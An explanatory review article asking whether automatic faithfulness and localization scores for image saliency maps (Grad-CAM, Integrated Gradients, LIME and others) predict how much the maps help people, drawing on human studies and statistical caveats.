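# Do automatic faithfulness scores for saliency maps predict how much the maps help people?

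## Saliency maps and the two ways of judging them

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that shows how much each region mattered to a classifier's output, according to the algorithm that drew it. Researchers call these algorithms attribution methods, and have published many of them over the past decade or so for neural networks that classify photographs, X-rays and other images. The maps are meant for people who want to know why a network gave its answer, such as a developer looking for a bug or a doctor deciding whether to act on a diagnosis.

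A classifier labels a photograph of a husky standing on snow "wolf". An attribution method produces a heatmap that highlights the snow around the dog's paws and leaves the dog dark. This suggests that the network made the mistake because it had learned from its training pictures to associate wolves with snow. In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues trained such a classifier on a skewed set of wolf and husky photographs and found that it consistently used the background. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a similar set to test whether heatmaps help people.

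The highlighted snow is a claim about the network, not about how a zoologist would tell the two animals apart. If the network relied on the snow to make its decision, the map is right, however odd it looks. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) likewise treats heatmaps as claims about which parts of an input are more relevant than others to a model's decision. The paper is about software that processes language, but its argument also applies to images.

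Attribution methods define "mattered" differently, though. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it by comparison with a baseline x′, often an all-black image. For a network F and an input x made of n pixel values, an attribution is a list of n numbers, each giving one pixel value's contribution to F(x) relative to the baseline. Other methods measure how the output changes when a pixel changes slightly or a patch of the image is removed. Two methods can therefore produce different maps of the same decision without either being wrong.

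### Ten attribution methods

The plain gradient is the oldest method that recurs in the evidence. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel and displayed its absolute size, using the largest value across the three colour channels. A bright pixel is one where a tiny change would move the score a lot. Colin and colleagues, among others, call this method "Saliency", which is confusing because every method on the list produces saliency maps.

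Gradient times Input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's own value. In a linear model, that product is the pixel's exact contribution to the score, and the resulting maps look sharper. But black pixels often have the value zero, so the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognised it correctly, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad*.

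Integrated Gradients addresses a different problem: the gradient can be zero even for an input that changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, and the plain gradient gives the input no credit for the change. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along the straight line from a baseline (here x = 0) to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. In this example the result is 1, the full change in output. In general, the pixels' attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the network's outputs for the image x and the baseline x′.

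Plain gradients also look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the picture. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave a good balance, and that using more than 50 copies changed little. They suspected that the specks came from meaningless small-scale fluctuations in the derivative, but conceded that the specks might accurately mark seemingly random pixels that are central to how the network decides.

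Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass that computes the gradient by discarding negative values at each ReLU, a simple on-off unit in most of these networks, so that only positive contributions reach the picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the class score itself backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share.

Grad-CAM stops earlier, at the last convolutional layer, where the network has a stack of small grids, each recording where some pattern occurs in the image. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together, drops negative values and stretches the result to the size of the image. This produces a smooth blob instead of the specks that the plain gradient gives. *xAI-CV*, a survey of the field by Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), describes Grad-CAM as the standard that later methods were designed to improve on.

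The remaining methods change parts of the image and compare the network's outputs. Occlusion slides a blank patch across the image and records how far the class score falls at each position; Colin and colleagues used a patch one tenth of the image's size. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) describes LIME as approximating the classifier near one input with a simple model, typically a linear one. For photographs, LIME switches patches of the image on or off, and the simple model's weights for those patches become the map. Extremal Perturbation, which Ruth Fong, Mandela Patrick and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2019, searches for the region of a fixed area that keeps the class score highest when everything outside it is blurred.

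### Faithful, plausible, useful

A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what drove the network's output. If a network labeled an image "wolf" because of the snow in it, a faithful map marks the snow.

A saliency map is plausible to the extent that it matches what a person would expect or point to. Most people asked to justify the label "wolf" would point at the muzzle and ears, so a map that highlights the animal's head is plausible regardless of what the network used to classify the image.

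A saliency map is useful if people do a defined task better with it than without it. For example, maps that highlight the snow in twenty photographs are of some use if they help a developer correctly predict that the network will call a husky on a ski slope a wolf.

Writers on explanation often conflate faithfulness and plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg think is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case there. It is easy to conflate the two with images too. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth for checking their maps, so they looked through a random sample of 200 images and asked, among other things, whether the highlights fell only on the object. A map that highlights the snow would fail that test.

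An invented example shows that the three properties can occur independently of one another. Suppose a ranger who cannot tell wolves from huskies sees photographs one at a time, each with the classifier's label and a heatmap, and has to accept or reject the label. She doesn't know that the classifier uses only the brightness of a strip along the bottom of the photograph.

A map that marks this strip in thousands of faint dots is faithful. However, nobody would point to the bottom edge of a picture to identify a wolf, and the map does not help her tell right labels from wrong ones because it marks the same strip for both.

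If she were given a program that finds the animal's head and colours it red without consulting the classifier, she would probably find its maps convincing. But they would be unfaithful because they ignore the classifier, and they wouldn't help her because the head turns red whether the label is right or wrong.

In the last case, the ranger gets a rigged program with access to the answer key. It marks a patch of sky in the left corner when the classifier's label is right and in the right corner when the label is wrong. The classifier doesn't use the sky, and neither would anyone looking for a wolf. But if somebody tells the ranger after each photograph whether she chose correctly, she will learn what the corners mean within a dozen or so photographs, and her decisions will be close to perfect from then on.

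Jacovi and Goldberg give an example similar to the rigged program. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users do better with this system because its explanations look more sensible when it is right, but the highlights don't reflect how it reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that good performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness. The ranger's dotted strip shows that faithfulness doesn't guarantee good performance either.

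If her task is instead to predict which label the classifier will give to a new photograph, the dotted strip becomes the useful map. It draws her eye to the bottom edge, where a few examples of bright and dark ground may be enough to teach her the rule. The sky code doesn't help her with this task. It therefore makes little sense to call a map useful without naming the task.

Greater faithfulness can even make an explanation less helpful. Colin and colleagues observe that a complete list of a network's parameters would be entirely faithful to it, but no user could understand the list. A simplified account is easier to understand but may mislead. They expect the most useful explanations to lie somewhere in between.

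### Tests with people and tests without

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the evaluation of explanations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the tool, or students get homework hints and then take a test. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, or choose the better of two explanations. The second task, unlike the first, comes closer to measuring plausibility than usefulness. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal score as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

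Most work on attribution methods uses only functionally grounded evaluation, for practical reasons. Experiments with people take time and money and usually need approval from an ethics board. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that this may be more than a machine-learning researcher can manage. A program, by contrast, can score maps for thousands of images, and another laboratory can check the score using the same network, images and settings. Participants who have studied a classifier with one kind of map also can't forget what they learned before trying another, so Colin and colleagues tested each participant under a single condition and needed a new group for every additional method.

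Money is perhaps the weakest of these excuses, at least when a study can use lay participants instead of trained specialists, who cost more. Colin and colleagues paid online workers $1.40 each and estimated that evaluating one method cost about $50 per scenario.

There are two types of automatic metrics. Perturbation scores, such as deletion and insertion, measure how the network's output changes as pixels are changed in order of their saliency. Localization scores measure how much a map overlaps with a box or mask that a person has drawn around the object. The pointing game, for instance, checks only whether the map's highest point falls on the object.

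Perturbation scores are meant to measure faithfulness. Localization scores are closer to measures of plausibility, because the box marks where a person thinks the evidence should be. The idea behind localization scores is as old as saliency maps. Simonyan and colleagues expected influential pixels to coincide with the object, and entered their maps in an object-localization contest. But a network can use anything that predicts the label. In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf, their method gives some of the credit to the leaf. A localization score based on a box around the butterfly would count that as an error, although the leaf may well have contributed to the prediction.

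*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a clearer example, in which a developer worries that a network detects tennis rackets by the presence of a person in the picture. If the worry is justified, a map that exposed the problem would mark the person, and it would lose points for missing the racket. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels in any test of faithfulness for a similar reason.

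Whichever family a paper uses, its readers tend to assume that a method that scores higher on an automatic metric will help people more. This is the proxy assumption. It requires that the score track some property of the map, such as faithfulness, and that this property make people better at some task.

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted the first link early on. When changing pixels lowers the network's score, the map may have found the important pixels, or the network may just never have seen a picture altered that way. They could not think of an empirical test that would separate the effects of altering the data from errors in the network or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead.

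The second link has a reasonable argument behind it. People can't learn a network's rules from a map that misrepresents them, so some degree of faithfulness looks necessary for that purpose. The argument doesn't establish how much is enough or whether more keeps helping. It also doesn't apply to the ranger who only wants to know whether to accept a label. Chen and colleagues criticise a general mismatch here, in which researchers optimise narrow technical objectives but claim broad and often underspecified uses for their methods.

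Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functionally grounded evaluation, which relies on proxies, was most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or score being used. They said it might also suit immature methods and cases where human experiments would be unethical. They listed matching proxies to real tasks as an open problem. For saliency maps, the validation came late. Wojciech Samek and colleagues were scoring heatmaps by perturbation in 2015, but Colin and colleagues did not compare scores of that kind with measurements of how well people performed until 2021.

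## How human benefit is measured and compared with a metric

To compare an automatic metric with human benefit, researchers need the metric's score for each map or method and a measure of how much that map or method helped people. They have used at least four tasks to measure this benefit, and a good result means something different on each.

### Four tasks

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), participants did the ranger's job of accepting or rejecting labels. They saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and in most conditions a heatmap or some other explanation, then answered yes or no to whether the label was right. The study measured human-AI team accuracy, the share of correct final decisions by people who see the model's output. A high score means that people and the classifier together reach the right answer, which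 is what a hospital would want, but it doesn't mean that anyone has understood the classifier. A birdwatcher can reject the label "lorikeet" for a photograph of a bee-eater without looking at the heatmap.

Team accuracy also depends on the mix of right and wrong labels. The classifier in that study is right about 73 percent of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. A participant who accepted every label would score about the same on an ordinary sample. Nguyen and colleagues used equal numbers of correctly labelled photographs, mislabelled ones and ones altered to fool the classifier, so accepting every label would score only a third. Studies still need to report accuracy separately for right and wrong labels, because a map that only makes people accept more labels raises accuracy on the right ones and lowers it on the wrong ones.

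Forward prediction, the ranger's other task, asks people what the model will output. Colin and colleagues had participants study five images with the classifier's labels and, in most groups, heatmaps, and then predict its labels for seven new images. They went through this three times. The new images came without heatmaps, so that no map could give the answer away as the ranger's sky code did. For people who have studied K images, the measure is

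Utility-K = (share of new images on which people trained with maps match the classifier) / (the same share for people trained without maps)

A Utility-K of 1 means that the maps made no difference. In the husky scenario, people who had trained with Grad-CAM maps matched the classifier on 84.1 percent of new images in the last session, compared with 62.9 percent for people who had trained without maps, which gives a Utility-K of 1.34. The overall Utility score is the area under the Utility-K curve across the three sessions.

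A high Utility score shows that people learned a rule that applies to new images. They are scored on predicting the classifier's output, not the true label. In the husky scenario, the classifier got half the images wrong, so people who just named the animal would do no better than chance.

Being able to predict a model doesn't necessarily help people make decisions with it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same two kinds of explanation on both tasks in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Participants saw plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. It explained each judgement by showing either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Participants who had to predict the AI's answer were right 64 percent of the time with either explanation. Other participants had to judge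 the fat content themselves after seeing the AI's recommendation, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations. But when the recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly 63 percent of the time with the similar plates and 48 percent with the ingredient lists.

That gap had not appeared in forward prediction. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort is the reason, since people have to study the explanation to predict what the AI will do but can ignore it when making a decision. Neither kind of explanation was a saliency map, so it is unclear how large the gap would be for saliency maps.

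A developer may want to know in advance which kinds of object a classifier handles badly. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) therefore showed participants three photographs from one class, each with its map, and asked them to estimate what percentage of that class the classifier gets right. The score is the absolute difference between the estimate and the true percentage, so lower is better. A small error suggests that maps can help people find a classifier's weak spots, but it is little evidence of whether they would catch a particular mistake, so participants also predicted which of six further images the classifier would label correctly.

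In the remaining task, people answer questions about the image rather than the classifier. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, showed 62 people photographs of faces in which only the pixels ranked highest by an attribution method were visible. The visible share rose in ten steps from 5 percent to 60 percent, and at each step people said whether the face was happy or angry, or that they didn't know. Biessmann and Refiano then gave the same masked faces to the classifier, which allows an unusually direct comparison between a human measure and an automatic one.

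Good recognition shows that the top-ranked pixels carry information people can use. It is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map that highlighted the mouth and eyes would score well even if the classifier had used only the forehead.

### Conditions without a map and with an uninformative one

People can do most of these tasks to some extent without a map, so a study with no map-free condition can rank methods but can't show whether any of them helped. In the accuracy estimates, for example, if a classifier's true accuracies on four classes were 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, someone who answered 75 every time would be off by only 10 points on average. Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of map and had no group without maps, so their study can show which kind led to the smallest errors but not whether it beat a sensible guess.

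The condition without a map must also include everything else that participants normally see, such as the AI's recommendation. In the food experiment, people who judged the plates without AI help were right 46 percent of the time. The figure was 68 percent for those who saw the AI's recommendation and 74 percent for those who also saw an explanation. Comparing the first group with the last would attribute a 28-point gain to the explanations, although 22 of those points came from the recommendation.

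A map might also help for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Participants may look longer at a picture with a colourful overlay, or try harder because the experiment seems more interesting. Colin and colleagues therefore gave one group heatmaps of whatever stands out visually in the image, computed without the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues used a program that highlights the main object. If people do as well with such a map as with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM's benefit probably doesn't come from what it reveals about the classifier. For recognition from salient pixels, the equivalent control would be a mask of randomly chosen pixels, which Biessmann and Refiano did not report.

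An uninformative map can't replace the condition without a map, however, because it may do harm. In Colin and colleagues' ImageNet scenario, Integrated Gradients had a Utility of 0.98 and the uninformative map 0.94. Compared with the uninformative map alone, Integrated Gradients looks slightly helpful, but people did at least as well with no map at all. (The conditions in that scenario did not differ significantly, so this illustrates the trap and is not evidence that either map did damage.)

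### Ratings of trust and satisfaction

Many studies ask people what they think of the maps instead of testing them on a task. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated on a five-point scale whether the maps gave enough information to understand the decision and how strongly they agreed with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." A participant can agree strongly even when the classification is wrong. Higher trust is an improvement only when the classification is correct, and an average rating doesn't separate trust in correct classifications from trust in wrong ones.

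In the food experiment, ratings did not match performance. Participants who made their own decisions trusted the AI more with ingredient lists (3.68 out of 5, against 3.44 with similar plates), and 63 percent preferred it that way, but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often with the lists. Participants who instead had to predict the AI's answers trusted and preferred the version with similar plates. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of saliency maps, cites this work when it argues for judging explanations by objective performance.

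Kares and colleagues found a milder version of the same mismatch with saliency maps. One of their three groups estimated the classifier's accuracy better than the others, but the groups showed no significant differences in trust or satisfaction. Each participant had seen only one kind of map and had nothing to compare it with, which may have made the ratings differ less between groups. Ratings are still useful for finding out whether people would be willing to use a tool, but they can't be used to test whether a metric predicts performance.

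### Three meanings of "predicts benefit"

The claim that a metric score predicts human performance can mean three things. It can mean that, for one attribution method, people do better on the images whose maps score higher. It can mean that, on one task, people do better with the methods that score higher on average. Or it can mean that a metric that gives higher scores to the better methods on one task will also do so on another.

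The invented numbers below are for two saliency methods applied to the same three images. A separate group of people saw each method's maps and decided whether to accept the classifier's label.

| Map | Metric score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, image 1 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Method A, image 2 | 0.3 | 80% |
| Method A, image 3 | 0.4 | 90% |
| Method B, image 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Method B, image 2 | 0.6 | 60% |
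| Method B, image 3 | 0.7 | 70% |

Within each method, the metric perfectly predicts how people's accuracy varies across images, with each 0.1 rise in score matching a rise of 10 percentage points in correct decisions. But it ranks the two methods in the wrong order. Method B has an average score of 0.6 and method A has 0.3, yet people decide correctly 60 percent of the time with B and 80 percent with A.

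Conversely, a metric could identify the better method without predicting which images people would get wrong. This would happen if people were right 60 percent of the time on every image with method A and 80 percent on every image with method B, and the metric scored B higher.

Suppose a forward-prediction experiment also tests both methods, and people correctly predict the classifier's output on 65 percent of new images after training with A and 75 percent after training with B. The metric ranks the methods correctly for this task but incorrectly for the figures in the table. Colin and colleagues found that the order of methods by human results changed between tasks in this way. The plain gradient tied for the lowest Utility of six methods on huskies and wolves, and for the highest on a task with leaves. A metric that ranked the six methods the same way on both tasks would have been wrong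 on at least one.

Something close to the table happened in Kares and colleagues' study with the energy pointing game, a localization score that measures how much of a map's total intensity falls inside a box around the object. Higher scores went with smaller errors among people who used Grad-CAM, and also among people who used Guided Backpropagation. Yet Grad-CAM had the lowest average score of the three methods, and its users made the smallest errors. (The unit there was a set of three maps from one class, not a single image.)

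Which meaning matters depends on how the metric will be used. A hospital that planned to hide low-scoring maps from its doctors would need the metric to work across images. A benchmark that ranks attribution methods needs it to work across methods. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposes testing this by ranking the methods by their effect on users' accuracy and comparing that ranking with the metric's. Anyone who applies a metric validated on one task to another also needs it to work across tasks. Chen and colleagues propose that teams check whether a proxy metric correlates with success on their specific use, so that they don't have to assume it works across tasks.

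### Reading a weak correlation

Studies usually summarise the comparison with Pearson's correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. A weak r can mean that the metric doesn't predict how much the maps help people, but it can also result from too few data points, noisy measurements or an unlucky choice of images.

Small samples produce large correlations by chance. The usual test computes t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)) for n data points and calculates the probability that chance alone would give a value at least that far from zero. For that probability to be below 5 percent, |r| must exceed about 0.16 when the data points are 150 images, 0.81 when they are six attribution methods, and 0.997 when they are three methods.

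A study that compares six methods and finds no significant correlation between faithfulness scores and people's accuracy rules out very little. Even if the observed correlation were exactly zero, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.81 to 0.81. If the true correlation were 0.5, the study would detect it only about one time in six. In a large sample, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. A correlation of 0.16 across 150 images can reach significance but accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in people's accuracy.

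Noise also pulls correlations towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the human measure)

Reliability here is the share of the variance in a set of measurements that comes from real differences between the things measured. The reliability of accuracy on single images can be very low, because each image may get only a couple of answers. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, an average of 2.00 to 2.33 people saw each image in each condition.

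An image's true accuracy is the share of all possible participants who would decide correctly. Suppose it has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across images, so its variance is 0.2² = 0.04. A yes-or-no answer on an image with true accuracy p adds noise with variance p(1 − p), which averages 0.8 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.12 across images. Averaging two answers per image halves the noise variance to 0.06. The reliability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.06) = 0.4, and its square root is about 0.63.

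A true correlation of 0.3 would therefore appear as about 0.19, even if the metric had no noise. A study with 150 images would miss a correlation of that size about one time in three. A metric that correlated perfectly with people's true accuracy would show a correlation of only 0.63. Twelve answers per image would raise the reliability to 0.8, and the true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as about 0.27.

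Averaging over many images and people reduces the noise, but attenuation can also affect comparisons between methods if the methods hardly differ. In Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, about 30 people used each method, and their individual accuracies typically had a standard deviation of around 8 points, so each method's average had a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the methods' true averages had a standard deviation of 1 point, the reliability of the measured averages would be only about 0.3.

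On average, attenuation shrinks a correlation without changing its sign. It can therefore explain why a good metric correlates only weakly with human benefit, but not why a metric consistently correlates negatively with it.

Using a narrow range of images or methods also shrinks correlations. If a metric correlates at 0.5 with accuracy over a broad set of images, and a study uses only images whose scores vary half as much, the correlation falls to about 0.28, assuming the relationship is linear and equally noisy across the range. Correlations also shrink when nearly everyone succeeds. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, participants shown Grad-CAM maps accepted 98 percent of the labels that the classifier got right with high confidence, which left almost no differences for any metric to predict. Noise shrinks the correlation further. With a mean accuracy of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.04,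 the reliability of two answers per image falls from 0.4 to 0.15.

Studies can also narrow the range of methods they compare. After a pilot, Nguyen and colleagues dropped the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP because the maps looked too noisy to be useful. This was a reasonable way to use a limited number of participants. But an experiment that leaves out bad methods can't show whether a metric reliably distinguishes them from good ones.

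Pooling data from different datasets can shift a correlation in either direction, or create one where none exists. If A and B in the table of invented figures were two datasets instead of two methods, the correlation within each would be 1, but the correlation across all six rows would be −0.38. Real datasets differ enough for this to matter. When Nguyen and colleagues' participants saw only the label and the classifier's confidence, they were right on 73 percent of the ordinary ImageNet photographs and 58 percent of the photographs in a set of dog breeds. If the dogs also filled more of the frame, a map's highest point would land on them more easily. Pooling would then make high pointing-game scores look harmful, when participants had actually done worse because the breeds were hard to tell apart. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by computing a separate correlation for each dataset and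 method.

Colin and colleagues plotted 18 points together, one for each of their six methods on each of three datasets. Every method had lower Utility on ImageNet than any method had on the other two datasets. Any property that distinguishes the ImageNet images from the others will therefore tend to correlate with Utility across the 18 points, even if it is unrelated to the maps.

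## Localization scores and people's decisions about labels

The pointing game, the simplest localization score, counts a hit when a map's highest point falls on the object. An attribution method's score is its share of hits over many images. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the game for crowded photographs, where a map for "dog" might just as easily highlight the person holding the lead. The version that Nguyen and colleagues used has a tolerance of 15 pixels, so a highest point just outside the box around the object still counts as a hit. For a box 100 pixels square, this tolerance increases the target's area by about two thirds.

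Intersection over union, or IoU, uses more of the map. It keeps only the pixels above a threshold, then divides the area they share with the box by the total area that the pixels and the box cover. Weakly supervised localization goes a step further and draws the smallest possible box around the remaining pixels. The map passes if the IoU between this box and the one a person drew is above 0.5. ("Weakly supervised" means that the network learned from labels alone and never saw a box in training.)

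The energy pointing game needs no threshold. *SS-CAM* (2020), which took the metric from *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), defines it as

energy score = (sum of the map's values inside the box) / (sum of all the map's values)

Suppose a network labels a photograph "husky" and an attribution method produces the invented map below. Each cell stands for a block of pixels, and the box around the dog covers the six cells in bold.

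| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | **0.2** | **1.0** | **0.4** | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | **0.1** | **0.9** | **0.2** | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest value is in C2, inside the box, so the map counts as a hit in the pointing game. The values add up to 2.8 inside the box and 4.0 across the whole map, so the energy score is 0.70.

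With a threshold of 0.5, only C2, C3 and C4 remain. Two of them are in the box, and the three cells and the box together cover seven cells, so the IoU is 2/7, or 0.29. The three cells already form a rectangle, so the IoU is the same in weakly supervised localization, and the map fails. If the threshold drops to 0.2, seven cells remain, five of them are in the box, and the IoU rises to 5/8, or 0.63. The smallest rectangle around those seven cells runs from B2 to D4 and has an IoU of 6/9 with the box, or 0.67, so the same map now passes.

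Because the threshold matters this much, Nguyen and colleagues tried 19 values and chose the best for each attribution method. For weakly supervised localization, the best value for both Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation was 0.05, which is low enough to keep nearly everything the map marks.

The scores can also conflict. If C2 and C4 swapped values, the highest point would lie just below the box, and the pointing game would count it as a miss unless it was within the tolerance. The energy score would fall only to about 0.63, and neither IoU would change.

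### When the evidence lies off the object

All of these scores are based on the assumption that a good map highlights the object. That assumption is false when a network classifies a husky as a wolf because of the snow. If the snow accounts for 90 percent of the decision, a faithful map puts 90 percent of its intensity on the snow and gets an energy score of about 0.10. A program that coloured in the dog without using the network would score 1.0.

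Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, use the agreement between saliency maps and human explanations to judge the network's reasoning. Low overlap is then evidence against the network, whereas in a benchmark of attribution methods it is evidence against the map. Judging the network by overlap requires assuming that the map is faithful, while judging the map requires assuming that the network used the object.

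Comparing attribution methods on the same network reduces the problem, because the network relies on the background to the same extent whichever method draws the map. But a method that accurately shows this reliance will still score lower than one that leaves it out.

Researchers have tried to get around this by making artificial images in which they know which features determine the label, training a network on them, and checking whether the maps mark those features. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* that this isn't enough, because the network may not use all of those features. They trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. The network reached 100 percent accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map of that network would have scored lower for not marking the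 objects at the centre.

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand. Their main network takes an image with several coloured patches and outputs the colour that covers the most pixels. To detect a particular orange (red 255, green 127, blue 0), it checks each pixel's three colour values separately. Each check gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The network adds the three results, subtracts 2 and replaces any negative number with zero, so only a pixel of exactly that orange produces a 1. Later layers count the ones for each colour and turn the counts into probabilities. Every pixel in the patches affects the output, because pixels of a rival colour lower the probability of orange, but the plain background has no effect.

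This gives Zhang and colleagues an answer key for every pixel. They measure precision as

precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|

where aⱼ is the map's value at pixel j, and gⱼ is 1 if the pixel matters and 0 if it doesn't. This is the energy pointing game again, except that the pixels the network really uses have replaced the box that a person drew. The formula is therefore a reasonable test of faithfulness when the answer key is right. Zhang and colleagues also measure recall, which is high when the map covers most of the relevant pixels, and combine the two into a single score with a pass mark of 0.5.

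Grad-CAM found most of the pixels that counted towards the answer, but it lost precision because stretching its small grid to the size of the image blurs the map. It passed after Zhang and colleagues smoothed the answer key to allow for this blur. Extremal Perturbation also found most of the relevant pixels but included many others. Integrated Gradients and Occlusion failed with a black baseline and passed with the images' true background colour, a near-black grey (20 out of 255 in each channel). LIME failed with one common program for dividing the image into patches and passed with a newer one.

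So a method listed on a leaderboard as "Integrated Gradients" or "LIME" can produce faithful or unfaithful maps, depending on a setting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their colour-counting network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and that a method that passes their test may still be unfaithful on other networks. They didn't test any users, so their results can't show whether the more accurate maps would have helped anyone.

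### People judging labels with and without maps

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 320 lay participants for the accept-or-reject task. About half worked with ImageNet and half with Stanford Dogs, a collection of photographs of 120 dog breeds that most people can't tell apart. The classifier was ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers.

One group saw only the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Three other groups also saw a heatmap, each from a different method. The methods were Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation and a salient-object detector, which served as a control because it ignores the classifier. The fifth group saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph in the classifier's internal features.

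Each participant practised on five photographs with feedback and then judged 40 more without it. Before each judgement, participants read a short definition of the label and saw three random examples of it. Ten of the 40 photographs were obvious cases that served as attention checks, and the other 30 counted towards the results. Participants in the ImageNet experiment were excluded if they failed any check, while those in the Dogs experiment could fail up to two and still be included.

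Nguyen and colleagues also controlled how reliable the classifier's confidence figure was. On their easy photographs, the classifier was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On the hard ones, it was right with confidence below 30 percent or wrong with confidence of at least 80 percent, so anyone who relied on the figure alone would be misled.

The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The columns for all images include the photographs that Nguyen and colleagues altered to fool the classifier, and the other columns leave them out.

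| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet: all images | Right labels | Wrong labels | Dogs: all images | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44 | 85.62 | 60.80 | 61.71 | 75.14 | 41.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 89.14 | 59.38 | 60.56 | 77.85 | 39.47 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 86.67 | 60.31 | 56.67 | 79.03 | 32.48 |
| Salient-object detector | 72.06 | 83.77 | 60.42 | 61.67 | 71.17 | 46.18 |
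| Three nearest images | 76.08 | 89.28 | 63.33 | 57.20 | 79.56 | 33.01 |

On ImageNet, the three heatmap groups did not differ significantly, and people did about as well with a heatmap that contained no information about the classifier as with Grad-CAM. They did significantly better with the nearest images than with either. Nguyen and colleagues think the images helped because a bee-eater labelled "lorikeet" looks wrong next to three real lorikeets, whereas a heatmap tends to highlight the bird whether the label is right or wrong.

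On the dog images, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps or nearest images did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation. The Extremal Perturbation maps made people more likely to accept a label, whether it was right or wrong, but no better at telling breeds apart. Compared with the group that saw only the confidence, people with these maps accepted 4 percentage points more of the right labels but caught 9 points fewer of the wrong ones.

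Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation often highlighted the dog's face, which people found convincing even when the breed was wrong. The salient-object detector marked the whole body or sometimes irrelevant areas, so people distrusted its maps, rejected more labels and caught more mistakes. This is an after-the-fact reading of selected pictures, but it fits the acceptance rates. People accepted 73 percent of labels with Extremal Perturbation, 67 percent with confidence alone and 63 percent with the salient-object detector.

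Heatmaps look most useful when the ordinary photographs are reweighted to match how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. Automatically accepting every label above the best confidence cut-off then gives 80.79 percent accuracy. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.79 percent, and the best heatmap group reached 88.77 percent. That gain is worthwhile for an application in which most labels are right.

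But most of it came from easy photographs that the classifier labeled correctly, which dominate ImageNet. People accepted 92 percent of those labels without a map and 98 percent with Grad-CAM. When the classifier was confidently wrong, they caught 43 percent of the errors without a map and 40 percent with one. With the same reweighting, people who saw heatmaps or only the classifier's confidence did worse on the dogs than the classifier alone.

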